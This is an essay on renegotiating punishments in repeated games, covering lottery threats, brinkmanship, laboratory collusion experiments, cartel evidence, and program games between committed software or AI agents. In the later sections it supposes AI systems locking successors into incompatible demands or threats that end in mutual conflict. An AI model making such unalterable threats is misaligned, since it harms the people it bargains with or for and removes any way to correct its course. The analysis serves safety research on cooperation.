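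The parties now have more reason to renegotiate before the draw than after it. Before the draw, both can gain by agreeing to remove the risk. Afterward, one party owes the other money, and cancelling the debt would help one only at the other's expense. Maskin therefore suggests that a computer make the draw at the instant the challenge fails. The parties can still cancel the gamble before that, but the challenger has to share the benefit with the other party, which costs him more when the stake is larger.

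For example, suppose the challenger has 10 and his utility is the logarithm of his wealth. He would then value an even chance of winning or losing 6 the same as having 8 for certain. Removing the gamble saves 2, and if the parties split this equally, he pays 1. With a stake of 8, he pays 2. The stake can't exceed his wealth, so this method also works only if he has enough of it. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) likewise find that their result on contracts survives renegotiation if the parties are risk averse.

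Another way to use a draw is to hide it from the party who would propose forgiveness. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, study an employer who pays a worker more for good results because he can't see how hard she works. Once she has chosen her effort, both would prefer to replace the risky pay with a steady wage. If she expects this, she has no reason to work hard. Their contract deals with the problem as follows:

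1. If the employer offers new terms, the worker can secretly report this under the original contract.
2. The contract then tosses a coin that only she can see, and either improves or worsens her original terms.
3. If the terms have improved, she rejects the new offer and keeps them at the employer's expense. If they have worsened, she accepts the new offer.

The employer would lose by making an offer, so he makes none. If he could see the coin, he could adjust his offer to the result, and the punishment would no longer work. In a probabilistic threat, both players see the draw, so each knows exactly what they would save by forgiving. It isn't obvious how two parties could copy the hidden-coin version without a court, since something has to make the employer honor the improved terms. Attar and colleagues suggest a smart contract, a program on a shared digital ledger that makes the agreed payments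 automatically.

### Would the punisher take the risk alone?

A low probability helps with a different problem. Even if nobody offered to renegotiate, the punisher might not carry out his threat. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) observes that no state would deliberately launch a nuclear attack on an enemy able to retaliate in kind unless its own existence were at stake. A state cannot make this threat believable just by saying it might attack. Schelling points out that someone who says he may act admits he is free not to, and his opponent will expect him to choose the easier course.

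Schelling argues that the final decision must be partly outside the threatener's control. When two armies confront each other, a false alarm or a misunderstanding can start a war that neither government wants. Brinkmanship, in his sense, means deliberately creating such a shared risk. The threatener only has to enter a situation that might lead to disaster, without having to choose disaster itself.

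The threatener still has to be willing to run the risk that the punishment is carried out. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2004) show how a threatener who cannot commit himself could have a reason to do so. In their model, an aggressor demands a continuing stream of payments from a victim. If the aggressor's only weapon is all-out war, which would hurt him too, he never uses it, and the victim pays nothing. But suppose he can take a visible action that starts a war with probability p and otherwise changes nothing.

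Let x be what war would cost the aggressor per period, y what it would cost the victim, and b the payment. (The working paper is inconsistent about the signs of x and y, but its argument works if both are positive amounts.) The victim pays b as long as the aggressor has punished every missed payment. If the aggressor ever fails to do so, the victim stops paying for good. After a missed payment, he therefore compares getting nothing with a gamble that restores the payments unless it starts a war. He gambles if

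(1 − p)b ≥ px.

Suppose each side would lose 10 in a war and the payment is 5. At p = 0.1, the gamble is worth 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 to the aggressor, so he takes it. If p were above 1/3, he would give up. The victim would rather pay 5 than keep facing a risk of losing 10. Schwarz and Sonin use y instead of b in their condition, which fits the case they emphasize, where the aggressor takes almost everything the victim would lose in a war.

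They illustrate the idea with the Chevalier d'Eon, an eighteenth-century French diplomat in London who had secret papers about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. D'Eon wanted money and permission to stay in England, but publishing the papers would have made him a hated traitor in both countries. Instead, he published a pamphlet with a few fragments and hints. Each hint risked alerting the British to the papers, and the French government gave him what he asked for.

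Schwarz and Sonin require only subgame perfection, and their equilibrium fails the weak test for renegotiation. In the numerical example, when the aggressor is about to gamble after a missed payment, he expects 3.5 per period and the victim expects −5.5. If they skipped the gamble and the victim resumed paying, the aggressor would get 5 and the victim −5. In general, doing this raises the aggressor's expected payoff by p(b + x) and the victim's by p(y − b), so both prefer it at any p as long as b is less than y. A victim who expects this can miss payments and offer to resume them whenever the aggressor is about to act.

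The same test rules out some stranger equilibria that Schwarz and Sonin describe. In one, the aggressor risks war every five years even though the victim has always paid, because he would lose credibility and future payments if he stopped. Both would gain by agreeing to end the practice. Schwarz and Sonin suggest that occasional violence by the Irish Republican Army may have served such a purpose, but acknowledge that a more efficient equilibrium produces the same concessions without violence.

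In their model, players cannot forgive after the draw because a war, once started, cannot be stopped. They contrast this with strikes and lawsuits, which the parties can settle at any stage. That assumption protects the threat when players in the prisoner's dilemma would gain the most from calling off the punishment. It is reasonable for a nuclear war, but less so for most other punishments. The version published in 2008 also applies the results to negotiations within and between firms, but a manager who has dismissed a worker can often rehire her. If the harm lies mostly in the future, as it does under permanent defection, the parties can still prevent it after the draw.

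If an aggressor acted the instant a payment stopped, the parties would also have no time to talk before the draw. Nobody could then call off the punishment before or after the draw, so a low p would deter a deviator just as it does without renegotiation. If the risk builds up gradually, however, the parties can talk while it is still small.

### A risk that runs until the parties settle

Schelling imagines a box with a roulette wheel that spins once a day, each time with a known chance of setting off total war. He switches it on and tells the Russians that it will run until they meet his demands and that he cannot stop it before then. Because this threat is meant to make an opponent act rather than deter him from acting, it has to begin before he complies. The daily risk must therefore be small, since a box that was sure to explode on the first day would destroy both sides before the Russians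 could give in.

Suppose the players similarly respond to a deviation by creating a risk that each suffers an irreversible loss of 18, and the risk continues until they settle. If the risk is 1 percent an hour, the chance of the loss is 21 percent over a day but only about 0.017 percent over a minute. The deviator's expected loss is therefore about 3.9 if they settle after a day and 0.003 if they settle after a minute. To offset his gain of 1, the risk has to last about five hours and 40 minutes. Both players face the risk until they settle, so both have good reason to settle sooner.

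Only compliance stops Schelling's box, so fast settlement does not defeat it. If the deviator could end the risk only by giving back at least what he had gained, settling quickly would make him give it back sooner, and the threat would deter him. But if the players can switch the box off whenever they both agree, he may not have to give anything back. The risk harms both players equally, so with equal bargaining power they will switch it off without either compensating the other.

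Schelling recognizes part of this problem. If the person who started the risk can also stop it, his opponent may hold out in the hope that he will lose his nerve. The more automatic the device, the less reason the opponent has to hold out. But an opponent who wants to be forgiven only needs to propose an end that both prefer to letting the risk continue, without having to outlast the other person.

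Some delay may be unavoidable. In another of Schelling's examples, a driver with an armed hitchhiker speeds up until a crash becomes likely enough to make the hitchhiker throw away his gun. Even if the hitchhiker gives in at once, the car needs time to slow down, and both remain in danger until it does. The risk during such a delay could deter a deviation, but the shorter the delay, the higher the risk per minute would have to be. If settling takes one minute, the risk must be about 5.6 percent a minute to offset the deviator's gain. At that rate, if the talks dragged on for an hour, the chance of disaster would be about 97 percent.

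## Experiments and cartel records on talking after a deviation

Renegotiation theory predicts that players will call off a punishment that hurts them both, and that a player who expects this will deviate. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) tested both predictions in the laboratory with 346 undergraduates at Case Western Reserve University, letting some pairs talk after a deviation and keeping others silent. Players forgave deviations much as the theory predicts but, contrary to the second prediction, deviated less when they could talk afterwards.

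### A game in which forgiveness should prevent collusion

Each subject played the part of a firm and chose a low, medium or high price in each of two periods, facing the same opponent both times. (The subjects saw only letters, and the instructions never mentioned prices.) The table gives a player's own payoff for each combination of choices:

| Own price | Period 1, other Low | Period 1, other Medium | Period 1, other High | Period 2, other Low | Period 2, other Medium | Period 2, other High |
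|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 54 | 54 | 30 | 56 | 56 |
| Medium | −24 | 45 | 114 | 4 | 90 | 96 |
| High | −24 | −24 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 120 |

Played alone, the first period would have one equilibrium, in which both players choose Low. The second period has three, in which both choose Low, both choose Medium or both choose High. Its payoffs represent the value of all future periods in an infinitely repeated game with a discount factor of 2/3. For instance, two firms that charge High forever earn 60 a period, which is worth 120 from the next period on. The 30 that each gets when both choose Low is the value of a permanent price war. The second period therefore reduces the threat of the grim trigger to a single choice.

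Suppose the players agree to choose High in both periods. A player who chooses Medium in the first period gets 114 instead of 60, so his gain, g, is 54. If both players then choose Low in the second period, each gets 30 instead of 120, so L and K are both 90. The threat of Low deters cheating, because the cheat gets 144 in total instead of the 180 he would get by keeping to the agreement. A threat to choose Medium in the second period is too weak, because he would lose only 30 after gaining 54.

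If the players can talk before the second period, they should settle on High whatever happened in the first, as in Ray's two-period game. The cheat would then keep his 54, and collusion in the first period should disappear.

Cooper and Kühn chose the payoffs to make this prediction as stark as possible, and they point out that renegotiation does not rule out collusion in every game. In their game, no second-period equilibrium rewards the injured player, so a cheat cannot do penance. If firms instead repeated the first-period game forever, a cheat could do penance by charging High for one period while the victim charged Medium and earned 114. With a discount factor of about 0.93 or more, that penance would sustain High prices and pass the weak test.

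Subjects played the two-period game 20 times, each time with a new, randomly chosen opponent. Nobody could communicate in the first ten rounds, and by Round 10 only 4 percent of subjects chose High in the first period, while 86 percent chose Low. From Round 11 on, Cooper and Kühn let different groups communicate in different ways. The table shows how many subjects then chose High in the first period, based on the round-by-round figures in their online appendix. The last column shows how many players chose High in the second period after only the other player had broken an agreement to choose High in the first.

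| Communication from Round 11 | Subjects | High in Round 11 | High in Round 16 | High in Round 20 | Victims who still chose High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 6% | 2% | 0% | – |
| One message proposing first-period prices | 68 | 37% | 10% | 4% | 9% |
| The same, with second-period prices that depend on the first | 74 | 49% | 20% | 12% | 33% |
| Open chat before the first period | 64 | 70% | 53% | 72% | 45% |
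| Open chat before each period | 76 | 82% | 80% | 88% | 65% |

Two of the three sessions with chat before each period reached a two-hour limit and stopped after Rounds 16 and 18. The 88 percent figure for Round 20 therefore comes from a single session.

### Threats made in advance

Among players who could chat only before the first period, the results fit the ordinary theory of repeated games fairly well. Almost every pair reached an agreement, usually to choose High. Players cheated 10 percent of the time when someone had also said that cheating would lead to Low in the second period, compared with 35 percent when no one had made that threat.

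After controlling for everything else the players said, Cooper and Kühn estimate that players who send a credible threat are 40 percent less likely to cheat, and players who receive one are 26 percent less likely. They treat only the figure for receiving as a causal effect, because players who have already decided to collude may be more likely to make threats, in which case the threat itself did not stop them from cheating. Results in the online appendix partly support this explanation. In a different statistical model that also controls for each subject's general tendency to cheat, the two effects are almost equal, at 23 and 22 percentage points.

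Threats also made cheating less profitable. Players who had sent or received an explicit threat, or had promised to be trustworthy, lost about 28 on average by cheating, while everyone else gained about 24. Collusion fell until Round 17, when 42 percent of subjects chose High, and then recovered as these threats and promises became more common.

The subjects who had to pick messages from a list could make the same threat but hardly ever did. In 90 percent of their explicit threats, the punishment was Medium, which reduces the cheat's payoff by 30 after he has gained 54. These threats had no visible effect. Of the subjects who received one, 65 percent cheated on an agreement to collude, compared with 56 percent of the rest. Cooper and Kühn don't fully explain why people who type freely choose the harsher punishment, but the theory does predict that the weaker one will fail.

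### What happened when players could talk again

Players who could chat before the second period tried to forgive cheating. After one player had cheated, somebody proposed that both choose High in 89 percent of conversations. Both players then chose High in 64 percent of pairs when somebody proposed it, but in only 14 percent when nobody did. These figures imply that a little under 60 percent of pairs returned to full cooperation immediately after a deviation.

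Players forgave too often for the threat to deter cheating. A cheat gains 54 and loses 90 if punished, so the threat works only if players forgive at most 40 percent of the time. Even if every pair that failed to forgive had chosen Low, a cheat would have expected to lose only about 37, less than the 54 gained. By Rounds 15 and 16, players who broke an agreement earned 35 more on average than players who kept one.

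Renegotiation theory also predicts that players who expect to talk later won't make threats they would not carry out. Among players who had a second chat, 2 percent of the conversations before the first period contained an explicit threat to choose Low, compared with 14 percent among players who did not.

Still, first-period collusion was higher than in any other group and did not decline. Many more players would have cheated if they had cared only about the money and had understood how often victims forgave.

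Cooper and Kühn's explanation is that the second chat let victims berate the cheats. Seventy-three percent did, often swearing even though the instructions had asked them not to. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." About half the cheats apologized. Threats that did not specify a punishment reduced cheating only among subjects who could chat again. Cooper and Kühn suggest that these subjects took such threats as a warning that cheats would be told off.

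The direct evidence for this explanation is thin. Cooper and Kühn divide the 76 subjects into 56 who never received a reproach and 20 who received at least one. The 56 broke only 2 percent of their agreements, and Cooper and Kühn infer that they behaved well to avoid being scolded. But players receive a reproach only if they cheat, so honest players would end up in the first group whether or not they minded being scolded. The other 20 broke 49 percent of their agreements overall and 52 percent after their first reproach, so being scolded evidently did not reform them. Cooper and Kühn call their account of the honest majority an educated guess, and guilt about having to face somebody one has just cheated would produce the same behavior.

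It is also unclear how long the advantage of talking again would have lasted. In Rounds 11 and 12, the difference between the two chat groups was not statistically significant. It emerged because collusion dipped among players with only one chat, but was rising quickly in that group when the experiment ended. Meanwhile, the financial reward for cheating had grown from 10 to 35 among players with two chats, and some of them might have noticed this if there had been more rounds.

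### Does reproach rescue the theory?

The experiment contradicts the prediction that collusion will collapse, but it supports most of the reasoning behind it. Players did want to call off a punishment that hurt both of them, and talking helped them do it. The error was in the last step, which assumes that a player who expects to be forgiven has nothing else to fear from deviating.

Unlike a price war, a reproach doesn't hurt the victim, and the victims in the experiment seem to have enjoyed it, so K is zero or negative. The cheat may mind it a good deal. It therefore works like a penance, because the two players can agree to skip the price war and go back to High prices, but the victim has no reason to give up the chance to complain. If the payoffs include reproaches, collusion supported by them can be renegotiation-proof.

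This defense is easy to make, since one could explain away almost any surprising result by adding a feeling to the payoffs. To test it, players must be able to renegotiate but not scold, and Cooper and Kühn ran a follow-up like this with the group that chose its messages from a list. They let each player send one more message before the second period about what he intended to do. Collusion didn't change. This suggests that the increase in the main experiment came from something players said in open conversation, not merely from the chance to coordinate again.

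The stakes were also small. Subjects received one dollar for every 130 points, so cheating on a partner gained them about 42 cents. If victims always forgave the monetary loss, a reproach would have to feel at least as bad as losing 42 cents to deter cheating. A reproach could easily feel that bad, but an angry message seems much less likely to deter a firm from a deviation worth millions.

Cooper and Kühn have other doubts about applying the result to companies. Managers may take no more offence at a broken price agreement than poker players take at a bluff. Managers also answer to colleagues, whose opinion probably matters more to them than a competitor's. And firms may select for people like the 20 subjects who kept cheating, which might leave too few of the others to sustain cooperation.

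### An experiment with the opposite result

Andersson and Wengström (2012), in *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, found that talking during the game did weaken agreements made beforehand. Their subjects played a prisoner's dilemma followed by a coordination game with two equilibria, one better for both players. As in Cooper and Kühn's game, players could support cooperation in the first stage by threatening to choose the worse equilibrium in the second. Sending or receiving a message before play made subjects significantly more likely to cooperate when they could communicate only then, but the effect was significantly smaller when they could also communicate between the stages.

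Andersson and Wengström set out to test something close to this in their 2011 working paper, where they note that players may use communication during a game to renegotiate, and so undermine the credibility of cooperation. In both experiments, later talk weakened the effect of what players said at the start, but the results differ on whether later talk replaced any of that effect.

The experiments differ most obviously in what players could say. Cooper and Kühn point out that Andersson and Wengström used a limited set of messages, so a victim could propose a return to cooperation but could not scold the cheat. On this reading, Andersson and Wengström observed renegotiation by itself, while the open chat also let victims punish cheats by scolding them.

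A limited message between the periods did no harm in Cooper and Kühn's follow-up, but it did in Andersson and Wengström's experiment. The reason may be that later talk can only undermine a threat that would otherwise deter. Cooper and Kühn's subjects had three second-period equilibria to choose from, and when they picked messages from a list they nearly always threatened Medium, which was too mild to deter deviation. Andersson and Wengström's subjects could not make this mistake because they had only two equilibria, and so only one punishment. Removing Medium from Cooper and Kühn's game and then comparing limited messages with open chat would settle the question, but as far as these papers show, nobody has done this.

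### How far the result carries to other players

Cooper and Kühn later repeated most of their experiment at Florida State University. *Communication and Cooperation* (2016) reports the same ranking of the treatments, but more cooperation wherever players could communicate. Among the 48 subjects who could chat only before the first period, cooperation was nearly perfect, showed no dip, and was higher than among the Case Western subjects who could chat twice.

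At Florida State, Cooper and Kühn did not repeat the treatment with chat before each period, because cooperation there had no room to rise. The finding that renegotiation helps collusion therefore rests on students at one university, and changing the university had a larger effect than adding the second chat. They could not explain the difference between the universities. A second chat at Florida State would still have been a good test of whether renegotiation hurts collusion, because collusion had plenty of room to fall.

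The later study also shows that people rarely spell out a punishment when they must choose from a fixed list of messages. Cooper and Kühn let some pairs take turns sending messages, so one player could reply to the other's proposal. These pairs reached agreement far more often, but they did not cooperate more. In 1,140 games, only 17 pairs agreed on a plan in which second-period prices depended on what happened in the first period. Nearly all the other complete plans called for High in the second period regardless of the first.

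Yet the players did not behave as unconditionally as they had promised. In games where both had agreed to choose High in both periods whatever happened, 82 percent of players chose High in the second period if the other player had done so in the first. The figure fell to 56 percent if the other had chosen Medium and 45 percent if he had chosen Low. Players who punished in these games had given no warning, so their punishments came too late to deter the deviation. Warnings worked when players gave them. When a pair agreed on High and neither player's final message made the second period depend on the first, 44 percent of players followed through. The figure was 70 percent when one player's message included such a condition and 93 percent when both players' messages did.

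### When a deviation might be an accident

In all these experiments, each player saw exactly what the other had chosen, so a cheat had little chance of passing off a deviation as an accident. Cooper and Kühn's research assistants looked for conversations about whether a deviation had been deliberate, but these were rare. Cheats more often tried to justify what they had done.

Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, studied players who could not be sure whether a rival had cheated. Two firms each produced 3 or 4 units, and each saw only a price that also depended on chance. One firm's extra unit lowered the price by 1, but chance alone moved it up or down by at least 1 44 percent of the time, so a low price could mean cheating or bad luck. Without communication, subjects restricted output only about a quarter of the time.

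Subjects who could chat at the start of each repeated game colluded much more than those who could not. They colluded most when they had to keep their output fixed for two periods at a time. Subjects who could change output every period had to judge each other on a single noisy price, while a three-period wait gave a cheat longer to profit before anyone could respond.

Because players could chat only at the start, nobody could blame a low price on bad luck afterwards or offer to forgive one. Players can also forgive without talking. As Bigoni and colleagues note, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) studied repeated games in which the computer sometimes changed a player's chosen action. Successful strategies tended to overlook a first deviation and to return to cooperation after a short punishment. A player using such a strategy has decided in advance how much to forgive, and the other player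 can't talk him into forgiving more. This kind of forgiveness threatens deterrence less than an open invitation to renegotiate does, and it limits the damage when the deviation was an accident.

### A warning between cartel members

Real cartels have far more at stake than students in a laboratory, and their members can usually keep talking. Cooper and Kühn quote a document the European Commission found in its wood pulp case, decided in 1985. Finncell, which sold pulp for the Finnish producers, had an understanding with ENCE, the leading producer in Spain. The Finns would respect ENCE's dominance of the Spanish market if ENCE raised its prices in other countries. But if Finncell learned of prices below $360 "also in the future", it would reconsider its policy on sales in Spain.

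The words "also in the future" suggest that Finncell had already heard of ENCE selling below the agreed price. If so, it forgave the first deviation and threatened to punish the next one. That looks much like what the students did when they restored High prices and told the cheat off, except that Finncell also said what it would do if ENCE cheated again.

Finncell's threatened punishment also differs from the one in the laboratory. In the experiment, choosing Low hurts the victim as much as the cheat. Finncell threatened to sell more pulp in Spain, a market it had been leaving to ENCE. This would have hurt ENCE and may well have been profitable for Finncell, at least until Spanish prices fell. In that case ENCE could not have counted on talking Finncell out of it. If the sales would instead have started a price war that hurt both firms, the threat would have been as open to renegotiation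 as the students' was. The quotation alone isn't enough to tell which it was.

Cooper and Kühn observe that investigators have records only from cartels that colluded well enough to be worth prosecuting and were careless or unlucky enough to get caught. Cartels that fell apart because their members forgave every deviation would have left few records for prosecutors to find. The available records can therefore show that some cartels survive talking after a deviation, but they are a poor guide to how many do not.

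## Agents whose code cannot be renegotiated

In the experiments, everyone who forgave a deviation could still choose what to do after it. Suppose instead that player 2 hands his side of the repeated prisoner's dilemma to a program before play begins. The program cooperates until player 1 defects and then defects forever, and nobody can alter or halt it. Player 1 can deviate and ask for forgiveness, but the program will keep defecting. His best response is to defect too, so at δ = 0.9 he gains 1 from deviating and loses 18. Only player 2 needs such a program, because a return to cooperation takes both players.

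Fixed code would also make the lottery a credible threat. If the program responds to a deviation by defecting forever with probability 1/18, neither player can cancel the punishment before or after the draw, and that probability is high enough to deter deviation.

The argument has four premises:

1. Player 2 settles his response before player 1 decides whether to deviate.
2. Player 1 can verify what the response will be.
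3. Nobody can change the response after the deviation.
4. Player 1 has not already fixed his own code.

### A response that is settled and visible

A program's response to a deviation can remain open even when its code is fixed. A program that only counts defections can respond to a defection in only one way. But an agent built on a language model takes text as input, so the deviator can send it an apology. If the agent considers the apology when choosing its next move, the deviator can renegotiate with it without any change to its code. To settle the response in advance, player 2 must limit what the agent takes into account as well as fixing the code.

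Player 1 must then be able to see the response. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract that tells an agent how to play can work as a commitment if opponents cannot observe it. He found that it cannot if the owner and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating the agent, because the owner cannot influence an opponent with instructions the opponent never sees. Katz adds that these conditions will typically fail. Terms written only to motivate the agent or to share risk may then commit the agent as a side effect. For instance, a salesman on commission may compete harder for customers than his employer would, and rivals can predict this from the way such firms usually pay.

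With software, player 2 can publish the code, but player 1 still has to verify that this is the code that will run.

### Who could still rewrite the code

After a deviation, player 2 will lose 18 if his program carries on, so he has good reason to stop it. Economists met the same difficulty when they studied firms that commit themselves against rivals through contracts with managers, workers or lenders. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, note that the parties to a contract can usually rewrite it if they both want to, and that courts usually do not interfere. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) contrasts contracts with capital investment for this reason. A firm that has built an oversized factory cannot reverse that decision by agreement.

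*Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. The contract might oblige the firm to produce so much after entry that the competitor would lose money. But once the competitor has entered, the firm and its workers may both gain if the firm produces less. If they have the same information, they will rewrite the contract, and the competitor will foresee this and not be deterred.

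Private information can restore some of the commitment. If the firm or the workers know something the other side does not, the two sides may be unable to agree to cut output, because the informed side would gain by misreporting what it knows. Dewatripont therefore finds that excessive production can survive renegotiation, and that private information within the contracting relationship can help both parties against outsiders. *Commitment without Reputation* extends the analysis to a general class of games. If everyone can see the contracts, a player who moves second gets the highest payoff that any renegotiation-proof strategy can achieve when the first mover responds optimally to it.

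This solution requires two parties who must bargain with each other before they can change anything. An ordinary program has no interests and cannot withhold consent, so its owner can rewrite it alone. Player 2's commitment is therefore weaker than the firm's unless he gives up access to the code.

Even when the parties cannot renegotiate an agent's code, whoever operates the platform may be able to intervene. In June 2016, someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and diverted about a third of its money. The fund's rules delayed withdrawals for several weeks, which left time to respond. In July, most of the people who ran Ethereum's network adopted new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority kept the old ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic.

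The operators overrode the code against the thief's wishes, which is more than renegotiation requires. If a program were punishing two players who both wanted it to stop, nobody would object to an override. But the theft hurt thousands of investors, and operators would hardly go to the same trouble over a quarrel between two players. The case shows that people can override supposedly final code, but it is poor evidence of how often they will.

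The agent itself or its successors could still undo the threat. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni counts changes to an agent's own values as commitments. An agent that can adopt new values to make a threat credible can presumably drop them again, unless it also gives up the ability to change them. A new version of the agent may not inherit the threat. DiGiovanni imagines AI systems that lock their successors into particular demands, which would prevent this, but people usually release new versions of software to change what it does.

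The chance that code will be overridden weakens a threat in the same way as the chance that talks will succeed. Code that might be overridden can therefore support a threat with a wide margin, such as certain and permanent defection, but not the 1/18 lottery, where fixed code seemed most useful.

### When both sides have fixed their code

A threat can deter someone only if they can still respond to it. Suppose player 1 has also handed his side of the game to a program, and neither player has seen the other's code. Player 1 expects a single defection to go unpunished, so his program defects in the first period and cooperates from then on, but defects forever if player 2 ever defects. Player 2's program defects forever after any defection.

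In the first period, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets −1. In the second they swap payoffs, because player 1's program has gone back to cooperating while player 2's has begun to punish. From the third period onward both programs defect. Player 1 gets a total of 2.1 and player 2 gets 1.7, although cooperation would have given each 20. Neither player can now stop the permanent defection, which each had meant only as a threat.

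If player 2 sees player 1's program before choosing his own, he does better to tolerate the defection, which gives him −1 + 18 = 17. Player 1 could even fix a program that defects ten times before it cooperates. Tolerating all ten defections would still give player 2 0.46, compared with 0 from defecting throughout, and player 1 would get 26.5. Fixed code therefore favors the player who fixes it first, and he may use it to deviate rather than to deter the other player from deviating.

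This gives both sides a reason to hurry, which is dangerous if checking the other side's code takes time. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, and each discovers too late that the other has done the same. Each could include an exception for incompatible demands, but might leave it out, reasoning that the other would exploit it by demanding more.

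Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, describe two countries that must divide a territory worth 100 and will go to war if they cannot agree. A country that gives up the whole territory gets 0. A country that demands all of it gets 100 if the other gives in and −50 if they fight, so demanding everything is better than giving in when the other country's probability of giving in is above 1/3. If each country believes that probability is one half, both will rationally demand everything, and they will fight.

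### Programs that read each other

Programs can avoid some of these disasters if they can inspect each other's code. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as its input and returns an action. R. Preston McAfee proposed a simple one for the prisoner's dilemma in 1984. It cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate even though they play only once. If one player submits something else, the other's program defects, and the deviator gets at most 0 instead of 2. He cannot ask for forgiveness before he is punished, because the deviation and the response happen at the same time.

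Copying is less use when the players want different things. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé, illustrates this with two people whose AI assistants must agree on a time for a meeting:

| What the assistants choose | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
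| Both choose Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots, so there is no meeting | 0 | 0 |

Each player could submit a program that chooses his own favorite slot unless the other program always chooses its owner's favorite, in which case it chooses that slot instead. If each player expects the other to submit this flexible program, his best choice is a program that always chooses his own favorite. Both then submit inflexible programs, and the players don't meet, because although each program can read the other's code, neither contains an instruction to respond to it.

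DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé add such an instruction. A renegotiation program consists of a default program, such as "always Slot 1", and a renegotiation function, which replaces some outcomes with others that leave neither player worse off. It runs as follows:

1. It checks whether the other player has also submitted a renegotiation program.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both sides ran their defaults.
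3. It applies both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome and compares the results.
4. If the results match, it plays its part in the new outcome.
5. If they differ, it plays its part in the default outcome.
6. If the other player has not submitted a renegotiation program, it runs its own default against whatever he has submitted.

With the two stubborn programs as defaults, the default outcome is no meeting. If both renegotiation functions replace that outcome with Slot 3, each player gets 1 instead of 0.

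A player loses nothing by submitting a program that can renegotiate. If the other program does not renegotiate, or renegotiates to a different outcome, both players act as they would have without renegotiation. If both programs renegotiate to the same outcome, neither player is worse off and at least one may be better off. This argument requires an assumption about how the other program reacts, and it establishes only a weak preference. The paper assumes that players renegotiate when they have nothing to lose by it.

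### A floor under both payoffs

The players still have to choose matching renegotiation functions, and they may disagree about those as they did about the slots. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore let each program accept a set of outcomes, and this set may depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players.

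They then show that each player can safely add certain outcomes to his set. Suppose player 1 wants to hold out for Slot 1, which gives him 3 and player 2 1. He can also accept any outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and himself at least 1, since player 2 gets no more from these outcomes than from conceding Slot 1. Player 2 can likewise accept any outcome that gives player 1 exactly 1 and himself at least 1. The two additions overlap where both get 1, so the players can no longer end up with 0.

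In general, each player's floor is the lowest payoff he receives in any efficient outcome, roughly what he would get by conceding everything. In the territorial dispute the floor is 0, so war, which gives each player −50, no longer happens. The paper also shows that players will not always get more than their floor.

The floor has less effect in the prisoner's dilemma. In one efficient outcome, a player cooperates forever while the other defects, and the cooperator gets −1 a period. Permanent mutual defection gives each player 0 a period, which is already above the floor, so the guarantee does not rule out that punishment. Players may still choose to replace it, since they can attach any renegotiation function to their programs, and the replacement affects deterrence.

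The next table shows the result of applying renegotiation programs to the two fixed programs that ended in permanent defection, with δ = 0.9. Macé and colleagues allow a game that unfolds over many moves, but the numbers here are not theirs. Player 1 would get 20 by submitting a program that keeps to the agreement.

| What the programs do instead of defecting forever | Player 1, who deviates | Player 2 |
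|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Return to cooperation right after the deviation | 21 | 17 |
| Return to cooperation after one period of penance | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Cooperate from the start, without the deviation | 20 | 20 |

Both players do better in each of the last three rows than under permanent defection. Immediate forgiveness rewards player 1 for a default that deviates, while penance leaves him worse off than if he had behaved. Cooperating from the start is possible because the programs compute the consequences of the deviation before either player moves, and under this outcome player 1 gains nothing from a deviating default. So renegotiation in code need not destroy deterrence, provided player 2's program accepts only replacements that give a deviator no more than 20.

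### Whether forgiveness invites deviation

The proof does not establish that player 2 is that careful. It implies that player 2 does at least as well by adding immediate forgiveness, whatever program player 1 has submitted. This is true in the table, where forgiving raises his payoff from 1.7 to 17. But in ordinary repeated games, the harm from forgiveness comes earlier, when a player who expects to be forgiven decides to deviate. Two assumptions exclude this harm from the proof.

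One assumption is that the other program will not punish a willingness to renegotiate. If two programs fail to renegotiate, each must treat the other as it would treat the other's default. "Punish" is slightly misleading, because a program that became more aggressive on finding a forgiving opponent might be designed to profit, though in the basic version it could not succeed. Only a renegotiation program can be forgiven, and such programs compare defaults as if neither side would forgive. A program that defects because its opponent's code is forgiving therefore faces the opponent's unforgiving default.

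This protection weakens once the programs can adjust the sets of outcomes they accept. Lukas Finnveden objected that a player who always offers the floor as a fallback leaves the other with little to lose by demanding more. In the scheduling game, player 2 gets 1 at either Slot 1 or Slot 3. If he knows that player 1 will fall back to Slot 3, he can refuse Slot 1 and still get 1, while player 1 gets 1 instead of 3. In an update to their explanation of the paper, Macé and colleagues accept that this makes their original argument "pretty questionable". As a repair, they propose offering the fallback only to programs that have not become more demanding because of it. DiGiovanni's agenda describes this repair as apparently straightforward but not yet confirmed formally.

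He also objects that players may respond to a crude fact about an opponent, such as whether the opponent renegotiates at all, because they fear that looking at the details would leave them open to exploitation. A player who refuses to renegotiate might then bargain harder against everyone who is willing to.

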